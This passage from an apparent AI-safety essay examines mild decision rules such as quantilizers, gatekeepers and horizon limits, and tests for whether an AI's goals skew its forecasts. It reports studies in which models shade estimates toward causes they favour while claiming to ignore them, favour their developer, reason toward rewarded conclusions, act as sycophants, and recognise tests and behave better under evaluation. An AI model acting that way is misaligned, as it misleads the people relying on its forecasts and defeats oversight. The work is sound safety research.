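The calculation itself creates a more awkward problem. To find the top of its range, the agent has to work out how much a maximizer would achieve, and the simplest way to do that is to work out what the maximizer would do. The agent then has the drastic plan in memory, and only D's rules keep the agent from using it.

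### Teaching people what a model knows

The hospital could also do without an automatic D and use M only to inform people, who then make the decisions. This is harder than it sounds, because a network may contain information that it has never expressed in words.

In a 2025 *PNAS* paper, Lisa Schut and colleagues showed that people can learn some of this knowledge. They looked for concepts in the internal representations of AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, and kept those that another network could learn from examples and that seemed to be missing from human games. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to some of them, and then did better on new positions.

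Four players are a very small sample, and chess is an easier case because a program can check which move is stronger. Still, the result is encouraging for the proposal. AlphaZero is a maximizer, trained only to win, but the grandmasters learned from it an idea they could examine and use as they liked. However, selecting concepts for teachability leaves out anything in M that people cannot learn, and some of that may matter for safety.

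An idea can also help someone pursue a bad goal. If a manager learns from M that wards taking fewer blood samples record fewer infections, the manager could use this to correct the figures or to improve them dishonestly. Knowledge extraction keeps D mild only as far as the people who learn from M are mild.

### Checking a plan before anyone carries it out

Gatekeeper designs let a strong system propose plans but block the ones that fail a check. David Dalrymple and colleagues described a demanding version in 2024. It has a world model, a specification of which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier, which approves a plan only if there is a proof that the plan meets the specification in that world model. The proof may show that a bad outcome is impossible or put a limit on its probability. The system proposing plans can be used no matter how powerful or untrustworthy it is, because the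 verifier checks the proof, not the system's intentions. Scientist AI's guardrail is similar but relies on a predictor's estimates instead of proofs.

But the proof applies only to the model. In the Doom model at low temperature, a verifier could have correctly proved that no fireball would ever hit the player, and the player would still have died in the real game. A strong proposer makes this worse because it will find plans that depend on the model's errors, deliberately or not. As with simulated experiments, a separate team's model would be a useful second check.

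The approach is most realistic where engineers can write down the rules that matter. The fan in the isolation room suits it well, since its physics is simple and "the pressure must stay below the corridor's" is a precise specification. No publicly known gatekeeper can provide such proofs for something as messy as a whole ward. The predictive guardrails for language-model agents had mixed results and provided no proofs.

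### Asking what a maximizer would do

All of these designs restrict how the agent chooses or who carries out the choice. They can fail if the agent gets its options by asking M what a maximizer would do. Consequence-invariant training would not prevent this because, as with Bengio's "agentic questions", M can answer honestly without aiming to bring the plan about. A builder should not make M unable to answer such questions, since the hospital may need to predict what a ruthless supplier would do.

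Suppose a quantilizer has q = 0.1, and one way of falsifying the register is so intricate that staff would come up with it only once in a trillion attempts. The quantilizer then picks it at most once in 100 billion. Now suppose staff often ask computers for advice, and 1% of the time they would ask M which plan would bring the recorded rate lowest and then follow its answer. "Ask M and follow the answer" is then a plan with a probability of 0.01 in γ. M correctly predicts that this plan would produce an excellent figure, so it lands in the best tenth and the quantilizer picks it 10% of the time, which makes the falsification 10 billion times more likely.

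The inequality still holds, but the harm on its right-hand side has grown, because picking directly from γ is now dangerous too. This can happen even if the staff's habits have not changed since M was weak and gave harmless advice. The quantilizer's bound therefore limits the damage from a better M only if γ's own harm does not depend on M. MIRI points out that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if this would be very unlikely under γ. That protection weakens as consulting powerful AI systems becomes ordinary.

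Counting bits helps explain why a restricted D does not undo a search that M has already done. If M answers a question by naming the best of a trillion plans, it has narrowed the options by about 40 bits. Choosing from the best tenth of the remaining options narrows them by at most a factor of 10, or log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so D looks very mild when examined alone. If M's answer is the only option on the list, D carries out a maximizer's plan even when it picks at random.

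The table shows how the same thing can happen in each design.

| Design | What restrains it | How a maximizer's plan could get in |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | Random choice among trusted plans | "Ask M and follow the answer" becomes a common plan |
| Tiny controller | Few adjustable numbers | Training searches M for the highest score |
| Target-seeking agent | No credit for exceeding the target | The agent computes the maximizing plan to find the top of its range, then mixes it with doing nothing |
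| Knowledge extraction | People choose the action | People ask M for the best plan and follow it without understanding it |
| Gatekeeper | A veto on plans that fail the check | The proposer searches for the best plan that passes |

Arbital suggests that, in principle, a remedy would have to count the power of any other optimizer an agent starts against the agent's own allowance, even if starting it took almost no effort. Asking M a question is probably the easiest way to start one. The optimizer's power is hard to measure, however. Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2016 that it was not yet clear how to measure optimization, and that to their knowledge nobody had tried to penalize an excess of it. Builders can still impose cruder limits.

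### Limiting the questions

The most obvious restriction is to forbid D from asking M for the best plan, but a filter on wording won't achieve this. D could ask a million separate questions of the form "How many infections would the register show under plan k?", each factual and harmless by itself, and still act as a maximizer by taking the plan with the lowest answer.

Limiting the number of questions works better if D draws the plans it asks about at random from γ. Suppose D draws N plans, asks M to estimate the result of each, and carries out the best. It can pick plan a only if it drew a, which has probability at most N times γ(a). The quantilizer's proof then applies with N in place of 1/q, so the expected harm is at most N times that of γ. This method is also much easier to run than an exact quantilizer, since D never has to rank all the plans that anyone might propose.

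D must draw the plans before it asks M anything, and M must answer with estimates, not new plans. If D can choose each question based on the last answer, even a few questions are too many. Given a numbered list of 1,048,576 plans, D could run the halving search from the disinfectant example and identify the plan with the lowest recorded count from twenty yes-or-no answers. A single open-ended question is worse, because the answer can contain the result of a search of any size.

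These limits restrict what D may ask M without requiring M to know less. Doctors could still ask M anything about the causes of an outbreak. An engineer could enforce them in the code that connects M to D, which is much easier to inspect than the inside of either network.

### Limiting the length of plans

Shorter plans give an agent fewer opportunities to exploit M's mistakes. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives how far ahead an agent can safely look. Let each day's score lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the most by which M can misjudge the probability of any event tomorrow. Suppose the builder will tolerate reversals of up to ε. A larger reversal would mean that M prefers one policy by more than ε while reality prefers the other by more than ε. This cannot happen if the agent's effective horizon is at most

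H = ½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

If ε is one full day's score, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. An M that is never off by more than one percentage point allows a horizon of 11 days, equivalent to valuing each day at about 91% of the day before. Making M 100 times as accurate extends the horizon to 101 days. The formula therefore gives a builder a precise reason to improve M, although the returns diminish. However, it requires a limit on M's worst error in any situation, and test results usually reveal only the average error.

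A short horizon is a serious disadvantage for a mild agent because some side effects are slow. Bacteria may take months to become resistant, so an agent that looks 11 days ahead will prescribe antibiotics as if resistance didn't exist. D could ignore benefits beyond its horizon but still use M to predict harms beyond it, and reject plans if those harms are large. M's long-range estimates are less reliable, but D would use them only to veto plans, not to search for the plan that best exploits them.

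A limit on a plan's length also doesn't stop the agent from borrowing a maximizer's answer. "Ask M for the best plan and do it" is a short instruction, and so is a command that starts a program. The limit works only if it covers everything the plan sets in motion, including M's answer and any code the agent runs. Some plans would then be impossible to measure in advance, and a cautious D would have to reject them.

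### Limiting who proposes the options

The remaining restriction is on where the plans come from. Putting a strong proposer behind a gatekeeper makes the agent most capable, but the gatekeeper's model then has to withstand all of the proposer's search. If staff write the options and M only evaluates them, M has much less search to withstand. Ten plans from a committee reflect however clever the committee was, and D's choice among them adds at most 3.3 bits.

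This fails if the committee asks a chatbot to write its ten plans. The hospital could guard against that by drawing proposals from a model trained to imitate staff plans from before such tools were common. But that model's plans would leave out newer treatments and slowly go out of date. A more practical rule would require whoever submits a plan to record how they came up with it, and would send any plan from an open-ended search to the gatekeeper first.

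People will also miss good plans that a strong search would have found. How much this matters to the hospital depends on whether it lacks clever plans or facts. In the outbreak on ward 4, the hospital mostly lacked facts. Once people knew that the bacterium was spreading through the drainpipe, any plumber could propose replacing the pipe. M can therefore improve the options a great deal without proposing any, by giving accurate explanations to the people who do. Those people may then write better plans than γ contained before, and also more harmful ones, so the hospital would have to decide again whether it trusts the distribution.

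## Testing whether goals have leaked into beliefs

Even a mild D can carry out M's choices if M skews its forecasts, as it did to get the hygiene drive ordered. A hospital therefore needs a way to check a builder's claim that M's beliefs don't depend on anyone's goals. It can first review the design on paper, then test the finished system.

### Looking for incentives in a diagram

A causal influence diagram maps what affects what in an agent's situation. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define it as a set of points with arrows between them that never form a loop. Some points are the agent's decisions, some are utilities it tries to raise, and the rest are facts about the world. If a newspaper prints a forecast of a bank run and the builder scores it afterwards, the diagram contains these two paths:

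- forecast → depositors' reaction → run → score
- forecast → score

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if influencing that variable is a way to change the agent's utility. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. The first path passes through the depositors and the bank run, so the predictor may have a reason to control both.

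Their formal definition depends on how the utility would change if only that variable responded to a different decision. In the original bank example, printing 1 raised the chance of a run to 0.9 and gave an expected Brier loss of 0.1. If the depositors instead reacted as if the paper had printed 0, while the builder still graded the forecast of 1, the chance of a run would fall to 0.1 and the expected loss would rise to 0.9. The predictor's good score therefore came from the depositors' reaction.

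The builder can remove the incentive by cutting the arrow from the run to the score, for example by grading the predictor only on past bank runs. A printed forecast may still frighten depositors, but their fear no longer affects the score. Everitt and colleagues make a similar change to a system that is rewarded for clicks on the posts it recommends. Such a system might stir up users' emotions to make their clicks easier to predict. They would instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. If that model's predictions included the effect of earlier posts on the user, the incentive would return.

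Diagrams show that an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and the builder has to know all the arrows. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) points out that different training methods can produce different diagrams. A builder could easily forget an arrow like the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues added to their learners. The theorem also describes optimal agents, so it can't rule out that a trained network has an aim of its own.

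A diagram can also show when a forecast should depend on the task. In another of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a university predicts applicants' grades, and gender carries no information about those grades, so the best predictor can ignore it. Similarly, M can ignore the hospital's task when forecasting if someone picked the task by tossing a coin. But if managers ask for fewer infections because they have noticed an outbreak, the task is evidence of the outbreak, and an honest M should take it into account. A tester who changes the task therefore has to choose the new one at random and tell M that the choice was random.

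### Changing the task

The most direct behavioural test is to give the agent the same facts with different tasks. In one version, its task is to lower the recorded infection rate, and in the other, it is to find every infection. In both, the tester then asks how likely it is that a particular patient has a bloodstream infection, and the answers should match. The question must be about something the task can't change. Forecasts of next month's infections can legitimately differ, because the agent will act differently depending on its task. The tester can instead ask about the present, or about what would happen if staff carried out a specified plan.

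Suppose the hospital wants to detect an average shift of five percentage points. It takes n old patient records and gets a forecast for each one under both tasks. Language models answer partly at random, so a patient's two forecasts will differ even without a leak. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 15 points. Their average then has a standard error of 15/√n. If the hospital raises the alarm whenever the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, it will raise a false alarm 5% of the time. To catch a real five-point shift 80% of the time, it needs five points to equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, which gives

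n = (2.80 × 15/5)² ≈ 71.

With 71 records, the standard error is 1.8 points and the alarm triggers at 3.5 points. The table shows how many cases other comparisons need to detect the same shift with the same error rates.

| What the hospital compares | Assumption | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for the same patients under both tasks | A patient's two forecasts differ by about 15 points | 71 patients |
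| Probabilities for different patients under each task | Forecasts vary by about 25 points between patients | 393 patients per task |
| Yes-or-no answers for different patients under each task | About half the answers are yes | About 1,560 patients per task |
| Forecasts and outcomes, for questions that matter to the task and questions that don't | Each event has about a 30% chance | About 1,320 questions of each kind |

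A shift in forecasts between tasks does not by itself prove a leak, because wording alone can change a model's answers. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) presented language models with the same risks, described either as gains or as losses. Switching the description changed the models' recommendations substantially more than repeating the same question did, mostly to or from "uncertain". The tester should therefore word each task in several ways and check whether forecasts differ more between tasks than between wordings.

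*Resist and Update* (2026) is a good template for such controls. Pressure that should have had no effect made a 7-billion-parameter model change 77% of its answers, while matching changes in style or prestige changed none. The model also updated correctly when given real evidence. This last check is important because a predictor that never changes its answers would pass the other two.

Changing the task can't reveal a bias that M has under every task. If training rewarded the whole agent for low counts, M may underestimate infections whatever the current instructions are. In the proposal's design, M never sees the task, so giving D new instructions would reveal nothing about a leak during training. A more thorough test is to train two copies of the system on the same records with opposite tasks and compare their forecasts, though this requires a second training run. If a leak raises half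 the forecasts and lowers the other half, the errors can cancel out in the average, so the tester should also check different kinds of patients separately.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

Checking calibration can reveal a permanent bias. Suppose M gives a 30% chance to each of 1,320 possible infections and 1,320 possible equipment failures. If 35% of the infections occur but only 30% of the failures, M is underestimating infections, which the hospital wants to be low. The two sets of questions need to be about equally hard, because otherwise the difference may arise from M knowing less about infections. The agent must also have no influence over the outcomes or how the hospital records them.

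M can be well calibrated and still withhold information. If 30% of wards have outbreaks, a forecast of 30% for every ward is calibrated, even if M had evidence that some wards were at higher risk than others. Comparing M's Brier score with that of another good predictor may reveal the missing information. Neither calibration nor Brier scores can show which questions the agent chose not to investigate.

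Current models seem to be biased towards certain kinds of outcome. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested 16 of them on 60 inverted pairs of scenarios. Fourteen were optimistic, and the other two, both larger Anthropic models, were pessimistic. Alignment training reduced the bias in all five Qwen comparisons but increased optimism in all four Llama comparisons. Later training can therefore distort or correct a network's forecasts. A general bias is not a goal, but it could still make the hospital underestimate a plan's side effects.

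A more specific test is to check for errors that favour the agent's own plan, such as exaggerating that plan's benefits or its rivals' risks. A careless version of this test will flag unbiased agents. Suppose ten plans would each succeed 70% of the time, and M's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of five points. The highest of the ten estimates will average nearly 78%, so if D picks the plan with the highest estimate, that plan will look overrated. The tester can avoid this by committing the agent to plan A in a random half of the trials and to plan B in the rest, then comparing its forecasts for A between the two groups.

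Overconfidence may also have a more ordinary cause than leaked goals. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that agents judged their success less accurately after doing a task than before starting it, and that a preference for their own work did not explain their overconfidence. Even a careful version of the test misses any bias that A and B share. For example, if both plans reduce testing and M understates the resulting danger, its forecasts for A will be the same whichever plan the agent has.

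### What researchers have found in language models

All these tests assume that a model has reasonably stable beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) checked this for nine models in three settings: deciding whether to test patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each setting had 500 cases, and for each case the models were asked for three probability judgements and 13 decisions. Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number, the model's degree of belief.

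For the most capable models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power that Smolin and Wilder got from all the answers together. In some decisions, a missed case counted as 2, 4, 9 or 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and the strongest model moved its threshold for acting roughly as instructed. Weaker models were less consistent, and often needed more confidence to act when the decision was framed as a bet.

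These results are encouraging for the proposal because they show that a model can apply several decision rules to one belief. But the costs were only numbers in an instruction, with no apparent connection to the models' own goals. Smolin and Wilder also found that about half the variation in a model's stated probabilities for a case came from the line of reasoning it happened to follow. A tester should therefore have the model reason from scratch for each forecast.

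Models estimate less accurately when they seem to care about the result. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for their most accurate estimate of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause if it was below. A second version swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would favor the good cause half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates that favored the good cause about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time.

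Claude models often revised their assumptions until the estimate crossed the threshold, while saying that they were ignoring the bet. Qwen models were more likely to admit what they were doing. In a more realistic test, a user thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini showed a slight bias against Google.

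This is strong evidence that the models' reports depend on consequences, because the facts were the same in both versions. It is weaker evidence about which models keep their beliefs separate from their goals. As Betley and colleagues note, a model that shows no bias may not care which cause gets the money, and they developed most of the tests on Claude models. A shifted report also doesn't prove a shifted belief, since a model could privately expect 50 million spots and report 36 million. The hospital would get a wrong number either way, but it could hope to recover a better one from inside the network only if the model's belief hadn't shifted.

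Reinforcement learning can produce such reasoning. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, to write out its reasoning before answering. In one setting, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In four others, they rewarded it for always recommending the risky option, the safe option, the immediate payoff, and the larger but later payoff, respectively. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 answers to every prompt and learned from the best and the worst. They then gave it written principles that contradicted its training.

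As training went on, the model followed the principles less in all five settings, and its reasoning increasingly twisted them to justify what training had rewarded. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning towards a conclusion chosen in advance. In one case, the principles called for the greatest long-term benefit, but the model took the immediate payoff and wrote, "I may not even need it in a year." M should not have convenient beliefs about the future like this one.

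Howe and Carroll used a second model to score the reasoning from 1 to 5. When one of them scored 50 examples by hand, 46 scores were within a point of the model's. They also found that reading the reasoning could lead a small monitoring model to approve a violation it had caught when it saw only the answer. But they ran each experiment once, on one small model. Every training example rewarded the same unwanted behaviour, and they doubt a leading developer would train a model that way. They measured reasons for choices rather than probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show how far a forecast would have moved.

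Imitating people may not be enough to make a model's goals leak into its beliefs. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political reasoning on language models that had not been assigned personas. The models did not appear to show the motivated reasoning found in people.

Winning the user's approval is another goal that can leak into answers. *Pander Score* (2026) defines epistemic sycophancy as letting the user's apparent opinion affect support for a factual claim, beyond the effect of any new evidence the user has given. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a finding by Laban and colleagues that asking "are you sure?" made models change an average of 46% of their answers across ten models and seven tasks. It also cites evidence that harmless formatting changes can shift a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, so measures of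 sycophancy need controls too.

A model is sometimes right to change its answer when a user disagrees. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the user is right 80% of the time. If the model was 60% sure of its answer, Bayes' rule lowers its confidence to 27%, and it should switch. If it was 98% sure, its confidence should fall only to 92%, and it should keep its answer. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) therefore measures conformity relative to the model's uncertainty. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes "regressive" changes (from a right answer to a wrong one) from "progressive" changes (from a wrong answer to a right one).

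### Recovering beliefs from choices

A tester who doesn't trust an agent's stated probabilities can try to infer its beliefs from its actions. *General agents contain world models* proves that this is possible for a capable agent that accepts many different goals. The tester offers the agent pairs of goals and observes which goal in each pair it pursues.

Suppose a disinfectant cleans a sink 70% of the time. The tester tells the agent to treat the sink 20 times and lets it choose its goal, either that at most k treatments work or that more than k do. The agent's first action shows which goal it has chosen. The probability that at most 13 treatments work is 0.39, and the probability that at most 14 work is 0.58. A competent agent therefore switches to the "at most" goal when k reaches 14, and the tester estimates the success rate as 14/20, or 70%.

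For an event with probability P, the theorem limits the error in the estimate to

√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is the longest sequence of subgoals the agent can handle and δ is how far its chance of success may fall short of the best possible, as a fraction. If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, a sequence of 20 gives an error of at most 16 points, and a sequence of 200 brings this below five. Rare events are harder. If P is 1 in 1,000, the possible error with 200 subgoals is still more than three times P, so the tester could not distinguish a small risk of disaster from none.

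In an artificial world with 20 states and five actions, a simplified version of the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agent failed completely at some goals. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its world and can get from any state to any other, which isn't true of a hospital. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), addresses the case where the agent sees only part of the state.

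Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its choices and a world model. This method instead infers the world model from the choices and a goal, so the tester has to know what the agent is trying to do. If the agent secretly likes clean sinks and picks the "at most" goal only when that goal has at least a 75% chance of being met, it will switch at 15 instead of 14. The tester will then conclude that it believes the success rate is 75%, five points above its actual belief. Demski's closed ward posed a similar problem because two agents made the same choice from different probabilities.

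The method also recovers how the world works, which may differ from what the agent believes. To treat the result as a measure of belief, the tester has to assume that the agent acts almost optimally by its own model. It is still useful to compare the result with M's stated probabilities. If M reports 85% and the agent acts as though the probability were 70%, something is wrong with the report, the decision rule or the tester's idea of the goal.

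The theorem implies that if D is a trained network that can pursue many long-term goals, its choices must encode a world model of their own, whatever M contains. This is a problem for the proposal, because a builder who examined only M would miss the beliefs behind the actions. The same paper proves that an agent can pursue purely immediate goals perfectly without its choices revealing anything about how its world works. These results favour a D made of simple, readable code that gets all its forecasts from M.

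### When the system recognizes the test

A tester learns little from a system that behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it. Bengio and colleagues cite growing evidence that models can detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour. When Betley and colleagues added a note identifying the giraffe question as an evaluation, the bias fell on average. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned a possible test in only about 5% of the full reasoning they examined, but the possibility may have influenced it more often, because models don't always write down what influences them.

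Disguising the text may not be enough. LawZero describes a study in which Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models easily detected the disturbance. They could also learn from examples to distinguish random noise from dropout, a method developers have used in training that switches off parts of a network. The researchers discuss the possibility that a model could use such a signal to recognize training, whatever the text was about.

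A test is also much less sensitive if M can recognize its questions. Suppose M shades its forecasts by five points in ordinary use, but recognizes 90% of test questions and doesn't shade its answers to those. The average shift in the test is then only half a point. Detecting a shift one-tenth as large takes 100 times as many records, so the hospital would need about 7,100 instead of 71. If M recognizes every test question, the test can't detect the shading, however many records the hospital uses.

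The hospital can make tests harder for the agent to recognize by running them during ordinary work. It could vary the agent's duties at random between wards, store every forecast, and decide only later which ones to examine. A system that suspects any question might be a test would have a reason to answer all of them honestly. The exception is a situation that no tester could stage, such as an outbreak across a whole city. The hospital would have no earlier forecasts from such a situation to check, so it would have to rely on what it knew about how the builder had trained M.
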